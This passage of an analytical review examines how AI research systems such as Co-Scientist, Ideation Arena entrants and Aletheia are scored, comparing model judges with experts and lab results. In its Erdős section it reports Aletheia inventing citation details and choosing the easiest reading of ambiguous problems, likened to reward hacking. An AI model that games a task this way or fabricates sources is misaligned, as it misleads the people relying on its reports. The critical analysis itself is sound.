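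A high-rated band could look accurate only because it contains answers to easy questions. To check for this, "Towards an AI co-scientist" plots Co-Scientist's accuracy in each band next to that of Gemini 2.0, which answered each of the same questions 32 times. A comparison with the most common of those 32 answers would also be useful, because a majority vote is the obvious alternative to a tournament and takes far less compute.

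So the ratings carry information about correctness, at least for questions with one right answer. The contribution of evolution is less certain. On 134 questions where a rewritten answer ranked first, the best original answer was correct 70.9% of the time and the best rewritten one 75.4%. The difference is six questions, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 11. This result is too weak to support the statement in the paper's main text that refinement "substantially boosted" quality.

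GPQA also differs from research because its questions have settled answers, and it doesn't test whether an idea is new or worth pursuing. In a second benchmark, which is closer to research, Gottweis and colleagues collected 200 biology preprints that appeared after the model's training data ended, hid them from its web search, and asked Co-Scientist to rediscover the hypothesis in each one. Evolution raised the average score of the best hypothesis from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10 (confidence interval for the gain, 0.05 to 1.7). These scores also came from a model.

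The preprints also provided a test of the Reflection agent's reviews, which the judge reads before every debate. The test measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct idea gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the preprint benchmark the reviews had an AUC of 0.521, barely better than guessing, and guidance from the Meta-review agent raised it to 0.597. On GPQA the AUC was 0.629 without the guidance and 0.634 with it. These results are for single reviews, and a tournament that pools many comparisons may do better, but they suggest that the judge becomes much less reliable as the task gets closer to real research.

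Google DeepMind (2026) attributes the factual accuracy of Co-Scientist's claims to thorough checking against literature and data. In the GPQA test, giving the reviewer web search raised its AUC from 0.643 to 0.651. Search made a much larger difference to judgements of novelty.

### What other models and experts preferred

Gottweis and colleagues also compared Co-Scientist with several other models on 15 difficult goals that seven biomedical researchers had written. The team entered the models' answers and the researchers' own best guesses in the tournament, and Co-Scientist's ratings eventually passed them all. Hypotheses that Co-Scientist refined from the researchers' guesses were rated higher than those it produced by itself. However, the same judge decided all these matches, and only Co-Scientist could revise its entries in response to that judge's criticisms.

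Four models outside the tournament then ranked Co-Scientist's answers against those of three other models, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o1. All four ranked Co-Scientist's answers highest on average. Two were Gemini models, so only the two from OpenAI were independent of Google. The agreement makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one model, but the four might share a bias, for example toward long proposals with detailed experimental plans.

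People were less impressed with Co-Scientist. The researchers ranked the same four systems on 11 of their goals, with 1 as the best rank, without knowing which system had written which answer. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The four ranks on each goal add up to 10, so the other three systems must have averaged about 2.55.

The difference is too small to show a preference. If the experts had ranked at random, a given system would have averaged 2.36 or better about 40% of the time, and whichever system came first over the 11 goals would typically have averaged about 2.1. Gottweis and colleagues write that Co-Scientist was the most preferred system and that the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings, but they also say that the study is too small for reliable conclusions.

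The experts also rated each answer from 1 to 5. Co-Scientist averaged 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, higher than the other systems on both. The experts seem to have found its answers somewhat new and moderately important.

A larger group of doctors, nine cancer and blood specialists from one institution, judged 78 proposals for using existing drugs against cancer. Working in two groups, they rated each proposal on 15 criteria adapted from American grant reviews. Most ratings were favourable, and the two groups agreed well (a rank correlation of 0.745). But as Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge, an oncologist had already removed the proposals that looked implausible. The doctors also had no proposals from other sources to compare with. Their agreement shows that the ratings contain little noise, but not how they would have rated 78 proposals from a competent colleague or from the bottom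 of Co-Scientist's own list.

### Testing the ideas in the laboratory

An experiment is the best held-out check available, because neither the judge nor the search influences how cells respond to a drug. Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist's ideas on acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, and on liver fibrosis, scarring of the liver.

| Batch | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|
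| Leukaemia, drugs with earlier supporting evidence | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia, drugs with no known earlier evidence | 3 | 1 |
| Leukaemia, drug combinations | 7 | 5 in one cell line, 3 in another, 2 in both |
| Liver fibrosis, drugs aimed at proposed targets | 3 | 2 |

For the first batch, Co-Scientist considered 34 types of cancer and approved drugs from a list of 2,300. The team ranked drug-cancer pairs by combining two scores instead of using Elo ratings. One was the Reflection agent's review score, from 1 to 5. The other came from DepMap, a public database of experiments that switch off genes in cancer cells to find which ones the cells need. To be shortlisted, a pair had to score at least 4 on the first and 0.99 on the second. Oncologists then looked at thirty top-ranked leukaemia candidates and picked five according to their likely mechanisms. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited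 leukaemia cells in a dish. Dimethyl fumarate and pravastatin had little or no effect on the cell line shown. Cerivastatin and pravastatin are both statins, and the team had chosen them for the same reason.

For the second batch, the team asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML and withheld the DepMap scores and expert feedback. Experts still reviewed the list and selected three. Nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect on MOLM-13 leukaemia cells, while KIRA6 inhibited several cell lines.

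KIRA6 counts as a success, but the tests did not support the hypothesis behind it. The proposal predicted that the drug would be especially effective in leukaemia cells with a mutation called FLT3-ITD, and it named MOLM-13, which has that mutation, as the main target. The dose that halved cell viability was 10 nanomolar in KG-1a cells, 144 in NOMO-1, 870 in HL-60 and 1,750 in MOLM-13. In TK6, a non-leukaemic control line, it was 180. MOLM-13 was therefore the least sensitive line, needing about ten times the control's dose. The promising result came from KG-1a, which needed one-eighteenth of the control's dose. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

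In the combination experiments, the team looked for synergy, meaning that drugs given together do more than their separate effects would predict. Only two of the seven combinations were synergistic in both cell lines. For three-drug combinations, the team took each pair of doses of the first two drugs and reported the strongest positive interaction across all doses of the third. Picking the maximum makes synergy look stronger and more frequent than it is at a typical dose.

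The liver experiments used organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory. Co-Scientist proposed genes and proteins that control which other genes are active, and experts chose three of the top-ranked ones. Drugs against two of the three reduced fibrosis without harming the cells. One of them, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer.

In each case, Co-Scientist ranked the candidates and experts chose which of the top ones to test. Preparing the leukaemia prompt for combination therapies took a clinician less than an hour, and choosing candidates at the end took about three hours. Nature Asia reports that Google's team and the developers of Robin, a similar system published in *Nature* on the same day, both stress that a scientist always stays involved. That is sensible in practice, but it means the success rates measure the system and the experts together.

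The paper reports no control test of low-ranked ideas, so the successes don't show that the ranking works. Four of the eight single drugs for leukaemia worked, but nobody knows how many would have worked if the oncologists had chosen eight from the middle of the list or at random. Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish at some dose. With only eight drugs tested, the true success rate could also be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

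For a first test of cell viability, a blinded comparison of high-ranked drugs with a control group of low-ranked ones looks feasible. Reliably distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 20% one takes about 40 drugs per group. Gottweis and colleagues tested each drug at eight doses, three times each, which uses 24 wells of a 96-well plate. At that rate, 80 drugs on one cell line would fill about 20 plates, plus some wells for controls. They call large-scale experimental validation infeasible, which is true of animal studies and clinical trials but probably not of a cell test this size.

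The DepMap scores are a partial substitute because they also cover low-scoring ideas. Across about 40,700 drug-cancer pairs, those with higher review scores tended to have higher DepMap scores, meaning that the cancer cells were more likely to need the gene the drug targets. This links the model's judgement to laboratory data, but it concerns the review scores and not the tournament, and the reviewer could have learned about many of these genes from the literature. Genes that every cell in the body needs can also have high DepMap scores, and the team did not filter them out. A drug against such a gene would kill healthy cells in a patient as well as leukaemia cells in a dish.

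### How new the ideas were

Co-Scientist needs web search to judge novelty. When its Reflection agent rated ideas from papers that were already public, it scored their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. The lower score is more accurate, but it depends on the search finding the earlier work. Gottweis and colleagues warn that the system relies on open-access literature, so it can miss earlier work behind paywalls, and that it has little access to failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish.

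The paper gives reasons to doubt the novelty of some of the leukaemia drugs. Binimetinib had already been tested in a phase II trial in AML patients, where it did little on its own against relapsed disease with RAS mutations. Gottweis and colleagues reply that Co-Scientist proposed a different use, as an early treatment for patients who have not yet had other therapies. Later in the paper, however, they describe Co-Scientist's clinical analysis of the drug, which recommends it for frail patients who have already had many treatments, a group much closer to the one in which the trial was disappointing.

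In its own review, Co-Scientist found that other researchers had already studied the protein KIRA6 blocks as a target in AML, though not with this drug, and it rated the idea as moderately novel. Gottweis and colleagues see this as a sign that the system's judgement of novelty is reasonably well calibrated. But KIRA6 hardly fits the paper's definition of repurposing, which is a new use for an existing drug with an established safety profile, since the proposal notes that KIRA6 has never been through a clinical trial.

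The most striking claim that Co-Scientist produces new ideas comes from research on antibiotic resistance. Some pieces of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance and turn up in many different species. Microbiologists at Imperial College London had worked out how they spread but hadn't yet published the answer. They gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked why cf-PICIs are more widespread than similar pieces of DNA. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs attach to the tails of many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and so reach more species. This matched what the group had found.

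This case tests the ranking as well as the generator, because the system ranked the right hypothesis above other candidates, including one in which bacteria pass the DNA along in small vesicles that they shed. The answer was unpublished, so it can't have been in the training data or on the web, although published work may have contained enough hints to make it easy to infer.

But it is a single question, and the people who chose and worded it already knew the answer. The 200 preprints are the same kind of test on a larger scale, and Co-Scientist's results on them were much more modest.

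## Research ideas: model rankings compared with expert judgement

The experts who ranked Co-Scientist's answers barely preferred them to other models' answers, but eleven research goals were too few to show whether the experts and the judge really disagreed. Larger comparisons exist in computer science, where experts are easier to recruit and many ideas need few resources to test.

A score for an idea can track at least three things: whether experts like it, whether it is new, and whether it works when tried. The evidence suggests that these often don't go together.

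### Experts as judges in Ideation Arena

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 105 computer science researchers to compare research proposals from 24 systems. Fourteen were plain language models. The other ten were research agents, programs that lead a model through several steps of proposing and criticizing. There were five agent designs, each run on two models. The experts made over 6,000 comparisons.

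Each task starts from a published paper. A system receives the titles and abstracts of the works the paper cites, but not the paper itself, and proposes a new method without using the web. An expert in the field then reads two proposals without knowing which systems wrote them. The expert picks the better one on novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality, or calls a tie, or marks both as bad. Overall quality means which idea the expert would rather spend time and resources on, which is close to what a scientist wants from a search.

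A statistical model with the same win-probability curve as Elo turns the results into one rating per system. GPT-5.1 came first with 1293.8, and GPT-4o by itself scored 829.9. These models are already old, and Chen and colleagues warn that the order will soon be out of date. When they recomputed the ratings 200 times with a random half of the experts, the order barely changed (an average rank correlation of 0.980).

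Ratings on the five questions were very closely related, with correlations above 0.95. Chen and colleagues conclude that one general reasoning ability explains all five. Experts may instead form a single impression of a proposal and let it influence all their answers. Overall quality correlated especially closely with specificity, and the low-ranked proposals tended to be short, vague or missing an analysis of the problem. So it isn't clear that the novelty ratings measure novelty.

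### When searching over ideas helped

The biggest improvement came from AI-Researcher, an agent in which the model drafts several directions, selects among them and writes a structured proposal. With DeepSeek V3.2 as its base model, it scored 1276.5, compared with 1099.5 for the model alone, which moved DeepSeek from seventh place to second. On the usual Elo scale, a 177-point gain means the agent would be expected to win about 73 of every 100 comparisons with the base model.

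| Workflow | Rating on DeepSeek V3.2 | Rating on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1099.5 | 829.9 |
| AI-Researcher | 1276.5 | 971.8 |
| Virtual Scientists | 930.0 | 843.2 |
| ResearchAgent | 910.6 | 838.9 |
| SciMON | 871.7 | 728.1 |
| MOOSE-Chem | 820.9 | 675.2 |

The experts took no part in AI-Researcher's selection step, so their votes are a held-out check, and the gain appeared on both base models. But the workflow both searches over candidates and writes the result in a fixed structure that opens with an analysis of the problem, which experts seem to like anyway. Asking DeepSeek for a single idea in the same structure would show how much of the 177 points comes from the search.

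ResearchAgent and MOOSE-Chem look more like evolutionary search, because both have a model score ideas and refine them. With DeepSeek, they used seven to eight times as many tokens as the model alone and finished 189 and 279 points below it. This isn't quite a fair test of either agent, because Chen and colleagues switched off all literature search to give every system the same information, and MOOSE-Chem also lost the chemistry papers it normally uses. Still, repeatedly scoring and refining ideas doesn't guarantee that experts will prefer them.

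Experts slightly favored longer proposals, choosing the longer one 55.8% of the time when the systems were of similar strength. Adjusting the ratings for length gave a ranking that correlated with the original at 0.84, so some leaderboard positions depend on length. Length is hard to separate from substance, though, because a full experimental plan makes a proposal longer.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether experts favoured proposals that resembled the seed paper, the published paper behind each task. The models might have seen some of these papers in training, so a high rating could reflect memory. The researchers measured similarity with a model for comparing scientific texts, and subtracted the similarity that any two proposals on the same task would have. A system's rating had almost no correlation with closeness to the seed paper (−0.041 for overall quality and −0.082 for novelty,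 with both confidence intervals including zero).

This is reassuring about memorization but also a little disappointing. Every seed paper had at least ten citations, so someone had carried out its idea and others had found the work worth citing, yet experts gave proposals no visible credit for resembling that idea. The similarity measure may be too blunt to detect such credit, though. On average, a proposal scored 0.935 for similarity to the seed paper's idea and 0.933 for similarity to another system's proposal on the same task.

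### How often model judges agree with experts

The same comparisons can test language models as judges. Chen and colleagues had 14 models choose between the pairs that the experts had judged. On overall quality, GPT-4o matched the expert's choice 59.52% of the time, and the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched it 72.56% of the time. Guessing would score 50.57%. Most of the models scored in the low to mid 60s, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these judges are unreliable substitutes for experts.

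That conclusion needs some care, because the experts agreed with each other only 56.8% of the time on pairs that more than one of them judged. If a share p of all experts would prefer the first of two ideas, two random experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best possible judge always sides with the majority, so it matches a random expert with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. When experts agree with each other 56.8% of the time, even this judge can't match them more than about 68.4% of the time.

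Most of the models were within a few points of that ceiling. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was above it, which suggests that the pairs with several votes were harder than the rest or that the two agreement figures aren't quite comparable. Either way, much of the models' apparent failure as judges comes from disagreement among experts.

The same goes for feasibility, where only three of the 14 judges exceeded 60%. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models have trouble spotting ideas that sound plausible but have weak methods. That may be true, but the experts also agreed least on feasibility (53.8%).

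The agreement rate also gives a rough idea of how much a search can gain. If the scores of a judge and an expert are both normally distributed, and the two agree on a share a of pairs, the correlation between their scores is

r = sin(π(a − ½))

An agreement of 65% gives r ≈ 0.45. If a judge with that level of agreement picked the best of a thousand ideas, its choice would be about 1.5 standard deviations above average on the expert's own scale, compared with 3.2 if the expert had read all thousand. That is a worthwhile gain, but it assumes that agreement stays at 65%. Late in a search, the candidates are closely related and would probably be harder to tell apart than the pairs in Ideation Arena, which came from systems whose ratings differ by up to 600 points.

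Chen and colleagues tested 11 of the judges for noise by swapping the order of the two proposals. Ten gave the same overall verdict between 70.6% and 92.5% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 45.0% of the time, so its choices depended heavily on which proposal came first. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was left out because its original version was no longer available. The judges chose the longer proposal 58.9% of the time, about three percentage points more often than the experts did. That difference hardly matters in one comparison, but over many rounds of selection it could make proposals longer.

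### An earlier ranker, trained on nothing and tested on conference reviews

Before Ideation Arena, the main evidence came from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). It compared ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing, who wrote one each, with ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To choose a model that would pick out the agent's best ideas, Si and colleagues tested how well different models predicted the judgements of human reviewers. They took 1,200 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and rewrote them as project proposals. Models gave poorly calibrated answers when asked directly for a paper's score or acceptance decision. They did better when shown one accepted and one rejected paper and asked which was which. On these pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 63.5% and GPT-4o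 61.1%.

The chosen model then ran a Swiss tournament, in which every idea goes through the same number of rounds, is compared each time with an idea that has a similar record, and gets a point for each win. Si and colleagues used five rounds because this best separated good ICLR papers from bad ones. After five rounds, the ten top-ranked papers had an average review score 1.73 points above that of the bottom ten. The gap was 0.95 after four rounds and 1.30 after six, so the larger gap at five may be partly due to chance.

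To check the ranker, the paper's first author also picked 49 of the agent's ideas himself. Only 17 of his picks were among the 49 that the ranker chose. Si and colleagues concluded that language models weren't yet reliable evaluators, although one person's selection is also a noisy standard, given how much experts disagree.

For the blind review, a language model rewrote every idea in the same style. In a small test, experts could then tell human ideas from AI ones no better than chance. The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews. They rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to be sure about feasibility.

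### Two human comparisons that disagree

*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn the abstracts of ICLR papers into problem statements that leave out the solution, and had other models propose solutions in three to five sentences. The proposing model drafted and criticized its own solution, and then an external critic accepted or rejected it. The critic gave no graded score, because the loop could have optimized against one. The median was five or six model calls per problem.

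Mishra and colleagues report two human comparisons between such solutions and the published ones, with opposite results. In one, they acted as evaluators themselves and turned their choices into Elo ratings:

| Entry (external critic + drafting model) | Elo | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published abstracts | 1187 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B + GPT-OSS-120B | 1119 | 14 | 5 |
| Mistral-24B + GPT-OSS-120B | 939 | 5 | 8 |
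| Mistral-24B + Mistral-24B | 927 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B + Mistral-24B | 828 | 1 | 16 |

The published work won easily. The win rates in the paper imply that the whole tournament had about 50 matches, including ties, or roughly 20 per entry. That is enough to separate the top of the table from the bottom, but not to measure how far the best model was behind the humans. Mishra and colleagues hid the labels, but published abstracts are often recognizable, so evaluators who knew the set-up could probably guess which entry was published. In one match, the published abstract opened by describing earlier work and its shortcomings, while the model's entry started with "We introduce".

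In the other comparison, 20 researchers judged pairs of solutions to problems from ICLR 2026 submissions, which the models couldn't have seen in training. Excluding ties, they thought the model's solution was more likely to solve the problem in 73.5% of comparisons and more original in 65.2%. The two solutions did about equally well on feasibility.

The differences between the two set-ups could explain the reversal. The problems, the judges and the questions all changed, and the 20 researchers read solutions that a model had extracted from the papers, while the tournament used abstracts. An abstract that mentions results has an advantage over a proposal without them, and a one-paragraph summary of someone's method may make it seem less developed than it is. Neither comparison shows whether models are better or worse than researchers at solving these problems, because nobody carried out the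 models' solutions.

Mishra and colleagues also had a language model grade solutions to 1,214 problems from ICLR 2025. Changing the judge from GPT-OSS-120B to Qwen3-235B raised the share of solutions that met the strict standard for success, from 74.05% to 84.12% for GPT-OSS-120B's own solutions and from 34.60% to 50.48% for Mistral-24B's. Both judges still ranked the three drafting models in the same order.

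### New to the reader or new to the field

Experts in Ideation Arena judged novelty using only the supplied abstracts and their own knowledge, so a proposal that repeats an obscure paper would look new. Model judges have the same problem. For example, Co-Scientist's reviewer overrated the novelty of published ideas when it had no web search. Si and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is hard even for experts.

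The measured rate of reuse depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same. Mishra and colleagues had their judge rate how closely each successful solution matched the published method. With a threshold of 5, models rediscovered the published solution at most 19.11% of the time, which Mishra and colleagues take as evidence of real problem-solving rather than recall. With a threshold of 4, the best model's figure is 83.77%, which would mean it mostly arrived at something like the published method.

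Some of that overlap may come from the problem statements. One problem is how a model could choose the number of "experts" (specialized sub-networks) for each token and adjust the total during training. The published solution was a gating method that determines the number of experts for each token, so the problem statement already contains much of the answer. This makes the overlap weaker evidence of copying, but it also makes the success rate less impressive.

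Language models also tend to repeat themselves. Si and colleagues sampled 4,000 ideas on each topic, and included the titles of earlier ideas in the prompt with an instruction not to repeat them. After they removed near-duplicates, about 200 ideas per topic (5%) were left. In the normal model from earlier, the best of 4,000 independent ideas would be about 3.6 standard deviations above average, but the best of 200 only about 2.7.

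Different systems may also converge on similar ideas. In Ideation Arena, proposals from different systems had a similarity of 0.933, about as high as the similarity between a proposal and the published idea. This is weak evidence of convergence, because the systems all read the same abstracts, and texts on the same narrow topic score highly on such measures whatever they propose. Measuring the similarity among proposals that several human researchers wrote from the same abstracts would show whether models converge more than people do.

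### Automated reviewers for finished papers

The AI Scientist, a system from 2024, and its successor generate research ideas, but they also run the experiments and write a paper. The AI Scientist used a language model to evaluate the paper. Such a reviewer has more evidence than a judge of ideas alone because it also has the experimental results, but it can still reward a paper for looking like the ones that conferences accept.

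The ICLR test by Si and colleagues gives some idea of what such a reviewer can do. The models did poorly at absolute scores, which a reviewer normally has to give, and even the best one misjudged more than a quarter of the pairs. Those pairs should be easier than average, because each had one accepted paper and one rejected paper. But the test used proposals rather than full papers, so it may understate how well a reviewer would do if it could see the results.

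Agreement with conference reviewers is a modest goal. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe blind peer review as overstretched, stochastic and often of poor quality, and decided not to use it to evaluate AI research. They gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and had its authors grade the result. These authors had spent months on the question, so they were much harder to impress with a well-written paper than a reviewer who has only an afternoon.

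The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors might judge an approach that differs from their own too harshly. But the result is more worrying for automated review because the agents could produce working code and complete experiments, which are the parts a reviewer can most easily check.

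### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

The most direct test of an idea's score is to carry out the idea. Si and colleagues proposed this as the next step after their study, and *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) reports the results for 43 projects, some based on human ideas and some on AI ideas. Experts rated the ideas before anyone had worked on them, and experts also rated the finished projects, on scales from 1 to 10. The scores after execution below are the original scores plus the reported changes.

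| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Experts rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution, and lower on all four afterwards. Ratings dropped significantly more for AI ideas than for human ideas on every measure, but the final gap rests on few projects and is small for novelty. A judge that perfectly predicted the experts' ratings before execution would have favoured the AI ideas, which turned out no better and probably worse.

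The main reason for the gap seems to be that reviewers who see only an idea, not a finished project, have to guess what the experiments will show. AI proposals apparently encouraged optimistic guesses. The people who carried out the AI ideas also made changes that may have weakened them. In six projects, for example, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarizes the study, such changes explain only a small fraction of the gap.

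The researchers also measured the outcome with expert ratings, so "worked" here means that experts who saw the results were impressed. The AI ideas also came from models that are now two years old, and newer models may propose more realistic projects. Ideation Arena doesn't test this, because its experts judged proposals that nobody carried out. Repeating the execution study with proposals from AI-Researcher and its base model would be expensive, but it would show whether the 177-point difference remains after the projects are carried out.

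## Written proofs filtered by a language model: 700 open Erdős problems

Experts often disagree about whether a research idea is good, but they usually agree about whether a proof is correct. Written proofs are therefore a cleaner test of how well a language model can substitute for an exact score. The model selects which proofs to keep, mathematicians read those, and the share of bad ones is the model's error rate on the proofs it kept.

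In December 2025, Google DeepMind tested Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on 700 problems that a public database listed as open. Aletheia's natural-language verifier passed answers to 212 of them, and mathematicians found that 13 of those answered the intended question.

### How Aletheia works

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a system with three parts that each make their own calls to a Gemini model. The generator writes a proof in ordinary mathematical English, the verifier reads it, and if the verifier doesn't approve, the reviser produces a new version. This repeats until the verifier approves a proof. If it approves none within a preset number of attempts, Aletheia returns no solution.

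Aletheia's verifier, like a formal proof checker, gives no graded score to optimize, so progress depends on how well the reviser repairs the current draft.

The verifier is separate because models check their own work badly while they are still producing it. Feng and colleagues found that a model could spot flaws it had overlooked once they separated the finished proof from the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may reward bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to a wrong conclusion.

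The loop works very well on contest problems. Human experts gave Aletheia's proofs 93% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They gave it 95% when it ran on a newer Gemini model from February 2026. In the 93% run, Aletheia answered 29 of the 30 problems and averaged 96% on those. On FutureMath Basic, Google's internal set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems and got over 82% of those right.

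Feng and colleagues see the missing answers as a strength. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers in return for more reliable ones, because few people can check research mathematics.

### From 700 problems to 13

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which held 1,179 problems by early 2026. "Open" on this site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. Some of the problems are famous, and others have hardly had a serious attempt.

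Aletheia worked through the 700 open problems between 2 and 9 December 2025. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, published the counts for every stage:

| Stage | Problems left | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as open | 700 | 100% |
| Verifier passed an answer | 212 | 30.3% |
| Mathematicians could mark the answer right or wrong | 200 | 28.6% |
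| Answer technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Answer addressed the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Answer apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |

Of the 200 answers that the mathematicians could mark, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Another 12 answers were too ambiguous to mark, for example because the question was open-ended.

The verifier is still a useful filter, because the team could not have read answers to all 700 problems and it removed 488 of them. But the team graded only what the verifier passed, so nobody knows how many good proofs it rejected.

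The human grading was also imperfect. Most of the mathematicians who did the first pass were not specialists in the problem's area, and they put speed ahead of precision, so the 137 answers judged flawed may include a few good ones. The first pass cut the list to 27 candidates, which experts then examined closely. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to problem 1051 and never reached agreement. One rejected it because it called an important step "standard" without proving it. The paper prints the proof from another run instead.

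The verifier also passed answers with smaller faults. The answer to problem 652 had the right logic, but it cited a theorem from a 1992 paper that the mathematicians couldn't find and quoted the wrong exponents. The answer to problem 1105 gave invented publication details for a real but unpublished paper. Such errors are typical. Training Aletheia to use web search greatly reduced citations of papers that don't exist, but Aletheia still cites real papers for results they don't contain.

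### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a problem Erdős had not meant to ask. Most of them used different definitions from Bloom's site, because the team had not given Aletheia the site's conventions. For example, "convolution", a way of combining two sequences, has two standard meanings. To get the sixth term, additive convolution uses pairs of positions that add up to six, such as 2 and 4, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to six, such as 2 and 3. A proof about one may not apply to the other.

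In other cases the problem statement itself was faulty. Problem 75 concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. Colouring a graph means giving each point a colour so that linked points have different colours. The problem asks for a graph that needs uncountably many colours, but in which every large finite piece contains many points with no links between them.

Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem supplies a graph that needs uncountably many colours although its finite pieces need very few. In the version Aletheia chose, any piece with 65,536 points needs at most seven colours, so some colour must cover more than 9,300 points, no two of which are linked. The proof is correct, but the intended problem also requires the whole graph to have no more points than the smallest uncountable infinity. The website's statement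 lacked this condition because the website had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős, who had left the condition out.

Better proof checking would not have caught this, because the proof did match the statement. A verifier that rejected every flawed proof would have left 63 answers, and 50 of them (79%) would still not have addressed the intended problem.

The loop may even favour misreadings. Feng and colleagues observe that the model tends to interpret an ambiguous question in the way that is easiest to answer, even if a human expert would see at once that nobody meant that. They compare this to reward hacking. Selection by the verifier probably makes it worse, because the verifier should reject the failed proofs that a hard reading mostly produces and pass the valid ones that an easy reading produces.

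Exact verifiers have the same weakness. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a search by Tsoukalas and colleagues over Erdős problems stated in the formal language Lean. The word "density" in one problem had three possible readings. The system disproved the statement under one and proved it under another, and the third is still open. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, stress that checking a formal proof doesn't establish that it captures the intended problem.

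### How many of the 13 were new

Four of the 13 answers were apparently new, according to the latest version of the Erdős paper, from February 2026. The other nine were already in the literature. Aletheia found the published solution for five of them. For the other four, judging by its logs, it produced a proof without consulting the published one, and people later discovered that the result was known.

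The number of new results was once as high as nine, but it fell as the team and outside experts searched the literature. Feng and colleagues describe this search, together with working out what each problem meant, as the longest and hardest part of the project. Problem 935 stopped counting as new after the paper was public, when Wouter van Doorn pointed out that Aletheia's construction matched one he had posted in November 2025 on the page of a different Erdős problem.

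Feng and colleagues call the count of four an upper bound, and the four results are modest:

- Problem 652 follows immediately from theorems already in print.
- Problem 1040 has two parts. Aletheia answered one with a simple example and got the other wrong.
- Problem 654 asks about n points in the plane, no four of them on a circle. Must one of the points have almost n different distances to the others? Aletheia found a counterexample by placing the points on two perpendicular lines, in mirror-image pairs. A point on the vertical line is equally far from both members of each pair on the horizontal line, so many of its distances coincide, and it never has more than three quarters of n different ones. But Erdős had also asked a version in which no three points may lie on a line, and Aletheia's answer to that was wrong.
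- Problem 1051 asks whether a certain sum is always irrational when the whole numbers in it grow fast enough. Aletheia proved that it is, and mathematicians working with AI later extended the result into a research paper.

The team judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises. They suggest that these problems stayed open because few people had looked at them, not because they were difficult.

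The loop's own contribution is harder to measure. Deep Think without Aletheia's loop solved eight of the 13 problems while using about twice as much computing per problem. This comparison favours Aletheia, because the 13 are problems that Aletheia got right, and a second run of Aletheia would probably have missed some too. Deep Think solved three of the four new problems and all four that Aletheia had rediscovered, but only one of the five whose solutions were already in print. Much of Aletheia's advantage here may therefore have come from finding papers rather than from checking proofs.

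### Why most of the accepted proofs were wrong

A verifier that does well on contests can pass mostly incorrect proofs on open problems, even if its error rates stay the same, because fewer of the proofs it reads are correct. Suppose it passes every correct proof and 5% of incorrect ones, and reads one proof for each of 1,000 problems. If the generator is right on 90% of them, as it might be in a contest, the verifier passes 900 correct proofs and 5 incorrect ones, so 99.4% of what it passes is correct. If the generator is right on only 2%, the verifier passes 20 correct proofs and 49 incorrect ones, so only 29% is correct.

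Repeated tries make this worse. If the generator can't solve a problem, every proof it writes is wrong, and each one gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. With a false-acceptance rate f per try, the chance that at least one of k wrong proofs gets through is

1 − (1 − f)^k

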